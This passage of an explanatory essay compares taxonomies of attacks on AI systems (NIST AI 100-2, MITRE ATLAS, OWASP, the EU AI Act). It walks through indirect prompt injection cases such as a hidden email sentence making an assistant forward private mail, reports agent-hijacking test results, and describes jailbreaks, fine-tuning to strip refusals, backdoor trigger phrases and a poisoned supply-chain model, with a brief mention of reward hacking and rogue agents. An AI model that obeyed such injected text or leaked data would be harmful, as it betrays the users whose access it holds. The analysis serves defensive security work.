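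The attack is targeted if the outsider wants this company's bank messages, and indiscriminate if he sends the same email to a million addresses and takes whatever comes back.

NIST's dimensions fit the case better:

| Dimension | Placement |
|---|---|
| System type | Generative, because the model writes text and tool calls |
| Stage | Deployment |
| Objective | Privacy compromise, because the outsider obtains restricted information that the system can read |
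| Capability | Resource control, because the outsider can put a message in the mailbox |
| Knowledge | Black-box, because he only needs to guess that the employee uses an assistant |

The technique is indirect prompt injection (.015), and the text of the NIST report has a more specific entry for the result, "compromising connected resources" (.039). The outsider could also succeed against an assistant that can't send mail. NIST describes attacks in which the model requests a web address containing the stolen data, or includes an image in its answer that the user's program loads from the attacker's server. The second method uses the same signal as the web bugs that told Graham-Cumming which of his spam messages had arrived.

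Small changes to the case move it to another class in the 2025 edition:

| Change | Class | Identifier in the text |
|---|---|---|
| The hidden sentence says that the assistant may not search the mailbox | Availability attack by indirect injection | .016 |
| It makes the assistant summarise a contract falsely | Integrity attack by indirect injection | .027 |
| It makes the assistant coax a fact out of the employee and pass it on | Leaking information from user interactions | .036 |
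| It makes the assistant send the same email to everyone in the address book | Integrity attack by indirect injection | .027 |
| There is no hidden sentence, and the employee gets the assistant to reveal mail that he has no right to see | Direct prompting attack on privacy | .018 |

The 2024 edition of NIST AI 100-2 classified the self-spreading email as abuse, along with phishing and links to malware. It also listed false summaries twice, as integrity violations and as a form of manipulation under abuse. In 2025 NIST moved all of these to integrity, after narrowing the abuse category to attacks on the restrictions that a system's owner imposes.

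### Where the older categories strain

Barreno and colleagues' 2010 games have two players, an attacker and a defender who bears the loss from every error. In the email case, the employee uses the system and loses the mail, while the company that built the assistant may lose nothing directly. A different company may have trained the model. NIST notes that the primary user is often the victim of an indirect injection, whereas in a direct prompting attack the user is the attacker. NIST suggests monitoring users and banning suspicious ones as a defence against direct attacks, but in the email case this would punish the victim.

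The learner's job has changed too. In 2006 it protected a computer system, so Barreno and colleagues could separate an attack on the learner from an intrusion into that system. An email assistant doesn't protect a system, and it has the employee's access to the mailbox. The hidden sentence attacks the learner and gives the outsider the same access as an intrusion would.

It is also hard to say what the model got wrong. Forwarding the bank's messages would have been correct if the employee had asked for it. A spam filter's correct label depends on the message, whereas the assistant's correct action depends on who wrote each part of the input. Applications can put markers around outside text to show where it came from, but the model processes the markers as more tokens, and nothing forces it to follow them.

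Finally, an attack's objective is a poor guide to its technique. The outsider can change a few words in the same hidden sentence to break availability, integrity or privacy. Almost every successful indirect injection also meets NIST's definition of an integrity violation, because the system misperforms and produces output that serves the attacker. In practice, an analyst would use "privacy" or "availability" to describe any further harm.

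### The case for calling it evasion

Evasion means changing an input at deployment so that a trained model gives the wrong output. Taken literally, that covers prompt injection. Let $p$ be the system prompt, $u$ the user's request, $d$ a document that the system retrieves and $a$ the action that the attacker wants. The attacker looks for an addition $\delta$ such that

$$f(p,\, u,\, d \oplus \delta) = a$$

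where $\oplus$ means inserting text. This has the same form as the evasion problem for images, except that the attacker controls only part of the input and has no reason to keep $\delta$ small. The limits are what the document has room for and what a human reader would notice.

The methods are also related. NIST says that optimisation-based attacks on prompts resemble attacks on predictive AI, and that some of them grew out of HotFlip, a method for fooling text classifiers. Attacks on prompts can be universal or transferable, as image perturbations can. Published defences also fail as earlier ones did, when somebody designs an attack around them. According to Kurakin and colleagues, attacks in one 2025 study got past twelve defences against prompt injection, raising the success rate from nearly 0% to over 90%.

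Evasion usually exploits a mistake in where the model draws a boundary, whereas an injected instruction can work because the model follows instructions well. The attacker may therefore not need to search for unusual input. Kurakin and colleagues cite recent work showing that optimisation-based methods are less effective on larger, newer models, while people writing ordinary sentences have continued to find attacks. The defences also differ. The owner of an image classifier can only try to make it more accurate under attack, but the owner of an email assistant can also remove its ability to send mail.

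Evasion and injection combine when a company puts a detector in front of the assistant to screen incoming text for injected instructions. The detector is a classifier with two labels, so an attacker who words an instruction to get past it has carried out evasion, and the error is a false negative, as in 2006. The same instruction must then make the assistant act, which is injection. NIST warns that such detectors can also be attacked and may fail on the same inputs as the model they protect.

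"Evasion" is therefore a correct but not very helpful label for the email case, because a defender can't learn from it that the dangerous text came from a stranger's message and that the assistant had permission to act on it.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Many security specialists see prompt injection as a new form of an old flaw, found for example in websites that use SQL, the language in which programs send commands to databases. A carelessly written website builds a command by joining fixed text to whatever a visitor types into a form. If the visitor types characters that end the expected value and begin a new command, the database runs that command too, treating the visitor's data as an instruction.

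The 2024 edition compared indirect prompt injection to "decades-old SQL injection attacks", because retrieving documents blurs the line between a model's data and its instructions. The 2025 edition extends the comparison to many vulnerabilities of applications built on language models. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, likewise calls hijacking the latest form of an "age-old" problem, the lack of separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. According to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025), the NCSC itself had said two years earlier that prompt injection might turn out to be the "SQL injection of the future".

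In December 2025 David C argued that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because it suggests the wrong remedy. Parameterised queries completely fix SQL injection. The website sends the database a command with a placeholder in it and sends the visitor's text separately, so the database can never interpret that text as part of the command. This works because a database handles commands and stored values differently. A language model doesn't treat instructions and data differently, since it only predicts the next token. Training a model to prefer instructions from the right source, marking outside text and detecting injections can lower the risk, but they all try to impose a distinction that the model doesn't have. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

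David C proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. The email case fits this definition because the assistant can read the mailbox and the outsider can't. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks a language model will always be open to confusion. Designers should therefore assume that an injection can do anything an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools.

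One rule he recommends is that a model should have no more privileges than the party whose text it is processing. The rule came out of an exchange between Willison and another programmer, Baibhav Bista. In the email case, the assistant would lose its ability to search and send mail as soon as it opened the stranger's message, so the forwarding would fail whatever the hidden sentence said. The drawback is that the assistant couldn't then reply to the stranger on the employee's behalf without asking. The rule is also awkward to apply when the user wants the model to follow outside text. An employee who says "do what the client asks in her last email" has made the email a source of instructions, and separating data from commands would not help the assistant decide which of the client's requests are acceptable.

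He also advises developers to be wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword a sentence in endless ways, and to log the model's failed tool calls, which may show an attacker still refining an attempt. He adds that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a bad use for a language model.

NIST and the NCSC disagree less than the title of David C's article suggests. NIST uses SQL injection to explain the cause of the flaw, and its advice on remedies is close to his. It says that current defences don't fully protect against injection and that designers may need to assume it will sometimes succeed. It suggests using several models with different permissions, or letting a model deal with untrusted sources only through well-defined interfaces. These designs come closest to a parameterised query, but they only limit the actions that outside text can cause.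 The model still reads that text in one sequence with everything else.

The comparison also affects whether prompt injection belongs in NIST's report. NIST leaves malicious pickle files to conventional software security because they would do the same harm without a model in them. A hidden sentence does nothing unless a model processes it, and its effect depends on what the model learned from data, so it falls within the study of attacks on learning systems. The two kinds of flaw can still occur together. NIST notes that a user might get an agent to run the user's own SQL commands on the system behind it. Ordinary restrictions on the database account would limit the damage from those commands.

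NIST's dimensions cover the attacker's control over a system's inputs but leave out the system's own privileges, which the attacker can exploit. An injection into a chatbot that can only write answers and one into an assistant with access to a bank account could therefore get the same entry, apart from the objective. An incident log that also listed the tools available to the model would show the difference.

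### Testing agents against hijacking

The tests that CAISI published in January 2025, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute, used AgentDojo, a framework from ETH Zurich. AgentDojo simulates an agent working in four settings: an office workspace, travel booking, the messaging service Slack and banking. In each scenario, the user gives the agent a legitimate task, and the agent encounters data in which an attacker has planted instructions to carry out a different one. The agent counts as hijacked if it completes the attacker's task. The institute's staff added attacks that told the agent to run a program from an untrusted address, send out the user's files in bulk or email personalised phishing links to people the user was due to meet. The agent often complied with all three.

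The agent ran on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, one of the best models at resisting AgentDojo's standard attacks. The strongest of those attacks succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from the US and UK institutes then wrote new attacks for this model using a random sample of the workspace tasks, and tried them on other workspace tasks they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so a real attacker might not need to know much about the target system.

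CAISI then looked at five of the attacker's tasks separately. They ranged from sending a harmless email to a scheme that copied the user's five largest files to an outsider, deleted the originals and demanded a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but it varied greatly between tasks. The ransom scheme shows how NIST's definition of availability has narrowed. The user loses access to the files, which is a loss of availability by the standard computer security definition. But the agent still works, so under NIST's definition there is no availability breakdown.

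Repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would succeed almost every time. The 80% figure means that the chances varied widely between attacks, and that some would have kept failing however often an attacker repeated them. Retrying helps an attacker most with attacks that succeed only some of the time, which may fail in a single test and succeed on a second attempt.

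The largest public test is the competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported in March 2026. In three weeks, 464 people made 271,588 distinct attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent did the harmful thing and its final answer gave no sign of it. That requirement suits attacks that harm the user, because users tend to read only the final answer. The attack in which the email assistant returns a normal summary would meet it.

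Participants' attacks succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that called tools were the most vulnerable, at 4.82%, followed by agents that operated a computer through its screen, at 3.13%, and coding agents, at 2.51%. Attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all of them. More capable models tended to be slightly more robust, but the correlation was weak and not statistically significant. CAISI, which helped with the analysis, also notes that more capable models weren't always more robust.

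The researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had broken Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model, while none of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, an open model, worked on Opus 4.5. One group of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Researchers had already found that attacks on image classifiers transfer between models in the same way. A company's model may therefore be vulnerable to attacks written for other models.

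These rates don't predict how often real attacks succeed. Participants saw the whole conversation before writing the injection and knew exactly which action they had to cause. An outsider sending an email would have neither advantage. Participants also had only one turn, so a patient attacker might do better. Dziemian and colleagues call their figures an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability, but more skilled attackers could presumably have achieved higher rates.

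Results from later in 2026 depend on how the testers defined success. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) tested one agent harness (the software that runs a model in a loop with its tools) 14,560 times. Two methods of judging gave similar rates of complete success, 5.6% and 5.3%, but different rates of partial compliance, 2.0% and 7.3%. In October, *INFUSE* (2026) reported that 19.6% of attacks succeeded according to a language model acting as judge and 15.4% according to a rule-based check. Newer models were not always safer. According to the language model judge, attackers compromised GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 12.6%, but the small GPT-5-Nano in 8.4%.

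A model might also resist an attack for reasons unrelated to injection. It may refuse to forward bank statements because it recognises theft, but still follow an injected instruction to do something harmless. Kurakin and colleagues therefore made the attacker's goal in each scenario a specific, harmless tool call unrelated to the user's request. They counted an attack as successful only if the model made that call with almost exactly the right details. They report that leading models now resist fixed attacks and nearly all those written by human competitors, but that stronger automated attackers still succeed against even the most robust models they tested.

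## Misuse as a fourth attacker objective

A jailbreak is a prompting attack meant to get around restrictions on a model's output. For example, a user might get a chatbot to write malware that it would normally refuse to write. The chatbot still works for everybody else and no restricted information leaks, so the attack breaks neither availability nor privacy. Whether it breaks integrity is debatable, because the answer is exactly what the user asked for. In January 2024, NIST added a fourth attacker objective for generative AI that covers jailbreaks.

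Older systems offered attackers little to misuse. A spam filter outputs one of two labels, and neither is dangerous in itself. NIST explains that a large model learns many capabilities from general training data, including some that its developer considers harmful. The developer then trains the model further to curb these capabilities, and attackers may try to restore them.

In a blog post on the 2025 edition, Cisco, where two of the report's authors work, calls the fourth objective "unique to generative AI". NIST calls it specific to generative AI in one passage and "especially relevant" to generative AI in another. The weaker claim is safer, because predictive systems can also be misused. For example, a face-search service might refuse to search for children, and a user might alter a child's photograph so that the service classifies it as an adult's. NIST's taxonomy for predictive AI has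 no misuse category, so an analyst could record this attack only as evasion.

### From abuse to misuse enablement

The 2024 edition called the objective "abuse" and defined it twice. In the general section on attackers' objectives, abuse occurs when an attacker "repurposes a GenAI system's intended use to achieve their own objectives". The examples are promoting hate speech, inciting violence against a group, and creating material for cyberattacks. The section on indirect prompt injection repeats the definition but adds the words "by way of indirect prompt injection". It also divides abuse into fraud, malware and manipulation.

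The two definitions conflict over jailbreaks. That edition treats jailbreaks as direct injections, which fit the general definition but not the longer one. The general definition is also so broad that it covers attacks already classified under privacy. For example, an outsider who makes an email assistant forward private messages has repurposed the assistant.

In 2025 NIST replaced abuse with misuse enablement, "a circumvention of technical restrictions imposed by the AI system's owner on its use". Preventing harm to others is only an example of what the restrictions might be for. The new definition moves several cases:

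| Case | Abuse, 2024 | Misuse enablement, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A user jailbreaks a chatbot to get malware | Yes, by the general definition | Yes |
| A scammer writes phishing emails with a model that has no restrictions | Yes, by the general definition | No |
| Planted text makes a chatbot recommend a fraudulent website | Yes, by both definitions | No, an integrity violation |
| A user gets a shoe shop's chatbot to write a poem, against its system prompt | Yes, if any personal purpose counts | Yes |

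The scammer in the second row does harm but doesn't attack the model, so the case falls outside adversarial machine learning. The word "enablement" suits the narrower idea because the attack ends when the user gets past the restriction, and any phishing or malware campaign comes later.

The older vocabulary is still in use. Cisco's post describes the objective as repurposing a system's capabilities and calls it "misuse violations", as NIST's index does. NIST's web page for the 2025 edition lists "abuse" as a keyword.

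### Classifying an attack without naming the harm

NIST has to explain how one category can cover malware, hate speech and everything else that an owner might forbid. Its argument has three steps:

1. Owners of generative systems impose technical restrictions on them, for instance through system prompts or training on human feedback.
2. The restrictions differ between models, but the techniques for getting round them are often the same for different models and different kinds of misuse.
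3. A taxonomy of attacks can therefore classify the techniques without specifying which misuse the owner wants to prevent.

The restrictions in the first step are not absolute, because training only makes a forbidden answer less likely. NIST cites a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt can trigger it. NIST adds that testing a model against attacks before release is still worthwhile, because it can make attacks take more effort than most attackers will put in.

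NIST's wording also covers restrictions that have nothing to do with machine learning. Its list of defences against prompting attacks includes a cap on the number of queries per user. Somebody who opens ten accounts to avoid the cap has circumvented a technical restriction on use, but the same method would work equally well on a website with no model. NIST's rule that attacks must exploit the statistical nature of machine learning ought to exclude this case.

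The best evidence for the second step is that universal suffixes work on many requests and transfer between models. But the step fails where a developer has removed the dangerous knowledge instead of training the model to withhold it. If a model lacks the knowledge, a technique that makes it agree to a request produces a useless answer, so the same technique can succeed for one kind of misuse and fail for another. NIST suggests removing dangerous material from the training data or trying to make a finished model "unlearn" it, but warns that attackers have recovered supposedly unlearned data.

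The conclusion therefore holds for classifying an attack but not for judging how serious it is. An analyst can record that a user got past a refusal without saying what the refusal was about. But to decide how urgently to respond, the company has to know whether the user got a poem or working malware.

### Is a jailbreak an integrity violation?

NIST's definition of an integrity violation, read literally, covers jailbreaks. The owner intended the system to refuse, so a jailbroken system misperforms against its intended objectives, and its output serves the attacker. The 2006 definition also fits. A model that has to refuse some requests does much the same job as a spam filter, and a jailbreak makes it accept a forbidden request, which is a false negative.

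Separating misuse from integrity violations is useful mainly because they call for different defences. In NIST's account, integrity violations let attackers exploit the trust people place in a system, whereas someone who jailbreaks a model is usually not deceived by its answer. NIST's measures against misuse include watermarking a model's output so that others can recognise it, and giving software defenders AI tools to find flaws before attackers do. Neither would help an employee whose assistant has been hijacked by a stranger's email.

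NIST doesn't say whether misuse or integrity takes priority when an attack fits both, so two analysts could classify the same jailbreak differently. A workable rule would be to call it misuse when the system's user wanted the forbidden output, and an integrity attack when the output misleads or acts against someone who relies on the system.

Whether a jailbreak counts as a security breach is debatable. The user has broken the owner's rule about what users may obtain, and has done so by technical means. But if the chatbot only writes text, the user has gained no access to anybody's computer or data. NIST leaves room for both views, saying that resistance to adversarial attacks may matter in areas beyond security, such as AI safety, and that adversarial machine learning is not a subset of either field. If the jailbroken system is an agent that can run commands or read a database, the user may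 also gain unauthorized access, which is clearly a security breach.

### Victims, owners and changes of policy

In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, so the people harmed are usually outside the system, such as those who receive the phishing emails. Sometimes nobody is harmed. Getting a shoe shop's chatbot to write a poem uses a little of the shop's computing time, and a researcher who jailbreaks a model to report the flaw is helping its owner. NIST's category is based on whether somebody broke a restriction, so the number of cases doesn't show how many people were harmed.

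A system can also have more than one owner. NIST notes that different organisations often collect the data, train the model and build the application. For example, a publisher might build a tool for crime writers on another company's model and try to get around the model's refusals to describe violence. The publisher owns the application and doesn't want it restricted, but the model's developer would see the publisher as a user circumventing restrictions.

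A system's owner can change what counts as an attack by changing the restrictions. If a company blocks its chatbot from giving medical advice, rewording a request for such advice to get past the refusal becomes misuse enablement. Before the block, the request was an ordinary question, and if the company lifts the block, the reworded version is an ordinary question too. Changing the written terms of use does not have this effect, because NIST's definition concerns technical restrictions. A user who asks a question the terms forbid and gets an answer at once has not circumvented a technical restriction.

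Whether something counts as misuse enablement depends on what the operator restricts, and other labels also depend on context. A message counts as spam because recipients don't want it, and the same message can be a harmless probe or a poisoning attack depending on whether the operator retrains on it. But the dependence on restrictions makes misuse statistics hard to compare. A company that restricts nothing will record no misuse enablement, while a cautious competitor may record thousands of cases. An incident log would need to state which restriction was in force at the time.

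### Retraining a model to remove its refusals

An attacker who can change a model's parameters doesn't need a clever prompt, because fine-tuning can remove the model's refusals or other built-in safety measures. NIST calls this fine-tuning circumvention.

Removing a model's refusals is a training-time attack whose objective is misuse. It is causative in the 2006 scheme because it changes the learner, and it also seems to meet NIST's definition of model poisoning. However, a poisoner normally wants somebody else to use the altered model, while a person who removes refusals usually wants to use it himself. If he published the altered model and passed it off as the original, he would also have poisoned the supply chain.

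Whether weakening a model counts as an attack also depends on purpose. The 2024 edition warned that ordinary fine-tuning to adapt a chatbot to a new use may weaken its safety training. A company that does this by accident hasn't attacked the model, even if the model ends up with the same fault an attacker would have caused on purpose.

A model behind a fine-tuning service has a clear owner, who can refuse the job or close the account. For an open-weight model, whose parameters (weights) anyone can download, it is doubtful whether the category applies. Someone who runs the weights on their own computer is arguably the owner of that system, in which case nobody else's restrictions apply to it. If the original developer still counts as the owner, the category covers the retraining, but the developer can't monitor the copy, correct it or ban its user. Licence terms don't settle the question,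 because they aren't technical restrictions.

The 2024 edition treated whether open models "should … be allowed" as a question of public policy. It compared cryptography, where society accepted that criminals would also have strong algorithms, with genetic engineering, where society decided that open access was too risky. It said people should resolve the question before models became too powerful. The 2025 edition says instead that a developer's release decisions affect what attackers can do. This suits a taxonomy better but leaves unclear whose restrictions count after release.

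A backdoor can also remove refusals. NIST describes an attack that poisons training data so that a particular word or phrase acts as a universal jailbreak for anyone who submits it. Planting the phrase requires control of training data, but using it requires only query access, so a user who learns the phrase can exploit it without having poisoned anything. The planting is backdoor poisoning with misuse as its objective, and each later use fits the definition of a jailbreak.

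The misuse heading (.04) in NIST's index contains only prompt injection. Jailbreaking and fine-tuning circumvention appear in the figure for generative AI but have no identifiers of their own, and the index does not list backdoor poisoning under misuse. An organisation could record all three under .04 and write out the name of the technique.

### Can researchers measure success?

NIST's scheme can file a jailbreak without defining harm, but an experiment has to decide which attempts succeeded. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that security problems in language models are less clearly defined than earlier ones, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. The four researchers, from Anthropic and ETH Zurich, warn that another decade of work may produce little meaningful progress. Their main comparison is with the evasion of image classifiers:

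| | Image evasion | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The classifier gives a wrong label | The model gives a harmful answer, which has no formal definition |
| Limit on the attacker | A small change, such as 8 steps on a pixel's scale of 0 to 255 | No agreed limit |
| Strongest attacks | Automated searches that follow the gradient | Often written by people |
| Cost of a defence | Lost accuracy on a fixed test set | Lost usefulness on an open-ended range of tasks |

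The limit on image changes exists because the right answer depends on the image. If an attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, "dog" would be correct and there would be no attack. A ban on instructions for making explosives applies whatever the prompt says, so it gives no similar reason to limit changes to the prompt. But without any limit, trivial cases count as attacks, such as asking a model to repeat harmful text the user just typed.

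Researchers first measured the success of misuse attacks by searching answers for particular phrases, and now usually use another language model to judge the answers. Rando and colleagues point out that many such tests count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless. Judges can also make a defence look better than it is. Suppose a judge detects 80 of 100 harmful answers, and a company installs a filter that works the same way. The filter blocks those 80 and the judge misses the other 20, so the measured success rate falls to zero while 20 harmful answers still get through.

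Models meant to resist fine-tuning are even harder to test because the attacker can change both the prompt and the parameters. A tester has to search a space that often has 1,000 times as many dimensions as the input. This threat hardly arises for image classifiers, where an attacker allowed to retrain the model could just make it inaccurate. A person who wants forbidden information can accept damage to the model's other abilities.

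The paper considers several replies, including that researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones, which are naturally messier. Rando and colleagues accept that demonstrating a real danger is valuable even when nobody can measure harm exactly. They want papers to say whether they aim to demonstrate such a danger or to advance scientific understanding, which they think needs narrower problems with clear rules.

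Another reply is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than evasion, because a language model only has to avoid certain outputs, whereas a classifier must recognise guacamole and also never call a cat guacamole. The counterargument is that a model can express the same knowledge in many ways, including through several answers that are individually harmless, so testers can't easily establish that it will never reveal that knowledge.

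Others argue that layers of filters and monitoring can make failures rare enough, or that newer models are already harder to attack. Rando and colleagues agree that such layers protect users, but say that outsiders have difficulty testing complicated and secret systems. They also distinguish average performance from the worst case, where they see little improvement. The 2026 agent-hijacking competition fits that distinction, since some models resisted attacks far better than others but none resisted every attack. Rando and colleagues' view that people write the strongest attacks may be out of date, at least for prompt injection, where Kurakin and colleagues found automated attackers more effective.

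NIST's definition suggests a partial way out of the measurement problem, because it requires only that an attacker break a restriction, even if the result is harmless. A researcher could give a model a rule that a program can check, such as never revealing a certain password, and count the failures exactly. Kurakin and colleagues did something similar by choosing harmless tool calls as the attacker's goals. The results might not carry over to dangerous content, though, since developers train models specifically to refuse it and may also filter the models' answers.

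## Other classifications and the uses made of them

NIST sorts attacks by the attacker's objective and capabilities, but security staff also use other schemes. MITRE sorts attacks by the steps of an intrusion, the non-profit OWASP sorts them by the risk to an application, and a 2019 list by researchers at Microsoft and Harvard sorts failures by whether anyone intended them. One incident can therefore have four very different labels, all of them correct.

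### What each scheme sorts by

MITRE's ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) copies the layout of ATT&CK, its older catalogue of break-ins to computer networks. Each column is a tactic, a goal the intruder has at that stage, such as getting in or staying in, and the entries below it are techniques for achieving that goal. According to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, the May 2026 release has 16 tactics, 14 of them taken from ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access, which ranges from sending a model queries to holding its parameters, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparations such as training a substitute model or embedding a backdoor.

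In 2020 Microsoft's own testers attacked an internal model that allocated cloud resources. They queried it enough to build a working copy, found inputs that the copy handled wrongly, and used them to make the real model approve requests it should have refused. Because ATLAS sorts attacks by steps, it records the exercise as one sequence. NIST's scheme classifies it as model extraction (a privacy compromise) followed by evasion (an integrity violation), and neither label shows that the extraction made the evasion possible.

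Since September 2025, MITRE has also graded each technique by the evidence for it (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). A "feasible" technique has worked in research, a "demonstrated" one has worked in a realistic test, and a "realized" one has been used in a real attack. NIST discusses real attacks in separate sections but does not grade its classes this way.

OWASP, which publishes guidance for software developers, ranks ten risks to applications built on language models. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the 2026 ranking. Prompt injection comes first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, which means giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. Two more entries, on the supply chain and on poisoning, resemble NIST classes. "Unbounded consumption" covers excessive use of computing resources, and "hidden context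 exposure" covers leaks of system prompts and similar material users are not meant to see. The other three are misinformation, flaws in the technology behind retrieval, and careless handling of a model's output.

These entries are of different kinds. Prompt injection is an attack, excessive agency is a design fault, and misinformation is a bad result that can occur without an attacker. This mixture suits a developer's checklist, though it would be a flaw in a taxonomy. The list also covers the system's own privileges, which NIST's dimensions leave out. In December 2025 OWASP published a separate list of ten entries for agents, including "rogue agents", which act outside their intended scope.

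*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) lists 17 ways a learning system can fail. Eleven are intentional, meaning an adversary subverts the system for some purpose. In the other six, the system does something formally correct but unsafe. One of these is reward hacking, in which a system trained by trial and error earns a high score in a way its designers did not want.

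| Scheme | Sorts by | Version | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 | Attacker's objective and capabilities | March 2025, with a draft successor from November 2026 | 23 classes |
| MITRE ATLAS | Step of an intrusion | Monthly releases (figure from May 2026) | About 101 techniques |
| OWASP lists | Risk to an application | 2026 for language models, December 2025 for agents | 10 in each list |
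| Kumar and colleagues | Whether an adversary caused the failure | 2019 | 17 failure modes |

NIST released its draft, SP 2400-102e2026, on 9 November 2026 and invited comments until 18 December. NIST calls the AI 100-2 series "historical". Five of the six people who wrote the 2025 edition also worked on the draft. According to NIST's bulletin, the draft concentrates on attacks on agents and has a separate index for them. The 2025 edition has no separate identifier for a hijacked agent. Readers who search for the draft by subject may miss it, because its announcement refers to "SI", for "super intelligence". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that an executive order told US agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications.

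### One backdoored model, four records

Suppose an attacker fine-tunes an openly released language model so that a certain phrase makes it send out customer records. He uploads it to a public library under a name close to the original's. A company downloads it and puts it in an email assistant that can read the customer database. The attacker emails the phrase to the company, and the assistant sends him the records.

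The table gives the entries that fit best. The ATLAS technique names come from the May 2026 data reproduced in *MITRE ATLAS* (2026).

| Scheme | Entries for the incident |
|---|---|
| NIST, 2025 | Supply-chain model poisoning (.051), and backdoor poisoning (.023) under privacy |
| ATLAS, May 2026 | Manipulate AI Model, then AI Supply Chain Compromise, then techniques for persistence and exfiltration |
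| OWASP, 2026 | Supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, excessive agency, sensitive information disclosure |
| Kumar and colleagues, 2019 | Backdoor, or attack on the supply chain |

Every scheme has an entry for the supply chain, so four companies' logs would match if they recorded only the attacker's route. Their totals would differ, because the same theft produces two entries in NIST's scheme and four in OWASP's. In the 2019 list, Kumar and colleagues describe a supply chain attack as tampering with a model while somebody downloads it, and a backdoor as the work of a malicious provider. An analyst using that list has to choose between the two, because this attacker tampered with a model and then became its provider.

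Each record also leaves something out. NIST's has no field for the assistant's access to the database, OWASP's omits the trigger phrase, and the 2019 entries omit the stolen records. The ATLAS techniques cover only what the attacker did, so the company's decision to give the assistant access to every customer's record could appear only among the recommended mitigations.

A developer would learn most from the OWASP record, because narrower access would have limited the theft whatever the model contained. An investigator would learn more from ATLAS, because each step may have left evidence in a different log.

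Before anyone finds the trigger, the company knows only that a downloaded model has sent out data. It can already record a supply chain problem and a disclosure, but it cannot yet tell whether the failure was intentional, which is the first thing it must decide to use the 2019 list.

The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) concluded that ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy and the OWASP lists each cover "only slices" of the threats. It proposed a broader framework, which gives analysts one more scheme to reconcile with the others. OWASP has instead mapped its ten risks to nine outside frameworks, including ATLAS and ATT&CK. These mappings help analysts translate labels between frameworks, but they can't supply details that nobody recorded.

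### Laws, standards and companies that use the terms

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples or model evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. The European Commission's first proposal used the terms "data poisoning" and "adversarial examples" in April 2021, before the first NIST report. The Act shares NIST's vocabulary but does not adopt its classification.

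The Act and NIST use some terms differently. The Act describes model poisoning as manipulation of pre-trained components used in training, whereas NIST's term covers any tampering with the model or its training process. Read literally, the Act's wording fits a company that continues training a backdoored model better than one that deploys it unchanged. The Act also uses "confidentiality" where NIST uses "privacy". It does not name prompt injection or jailbreaks. A hidden instruction in an email could count as an input designed to make the model make a mistake, but someone who jailbreaks a system they are allowed to use is not obviously an unauthorised third party.

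In April 2025, ETSI, a European standards body, published baseline security requirements for AI that use some of the same terms. The introduction lists data poisoning and indirect prompt injection among the risks that distinguish AI from other software.

In the United States, NIST asked the public for information on the security of AI agents in January 2026, and its notice in the Federal Register (2026) listed its 2025 taxonomy among the resources on the subject. NIST also has two related projects that give advice on dealing with threats. In August 2025 it proposed control overlays, which select and adapt measures from its general catalogue of security controls for particular uses of AI, such as a single agent or several working together. In December 2025 it published a preliminary draft of a profile that applies its Cybersecurity Framework to AI. NIST organises the overlays by use and the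 profile by security outcome, so attack classes can explain why a measure is included but do not determine the structure of either document.

Use of these NIST documents is voluntary. The OECD lists the 2025 taxonomy in its database of AI policy initiatives, but the listing doesn't show that anyone applies the categories.

The evidence of use is firmer for ATLAS. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) lists 16 companies that contributed to the latest expansion of ATLAS, including Microsoft, Siemens, JPMorganChase and Lloyds Banking Group. The project also wrote playbooks for simulating attacks, starting with prompt injection against company chatbots. In February 2026, MITRE (2026) applied ATLAS to incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent, mapping the attackers' behaviour to techniques and looking for chokepoints, the techniques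 on which attackers rely. Blocking a chokepoint may stop several different attacks, but analysts can find chokepoints only if the incidents are already described in a common notation.

### Do the categories help?

The usual argument is that people overlook threats they have no words for. Thoughtworks (2026), a technology consultancy that recommends assessing ATLAS, reports that in its experience teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to "a checkbox exercise", but it gives no figures.

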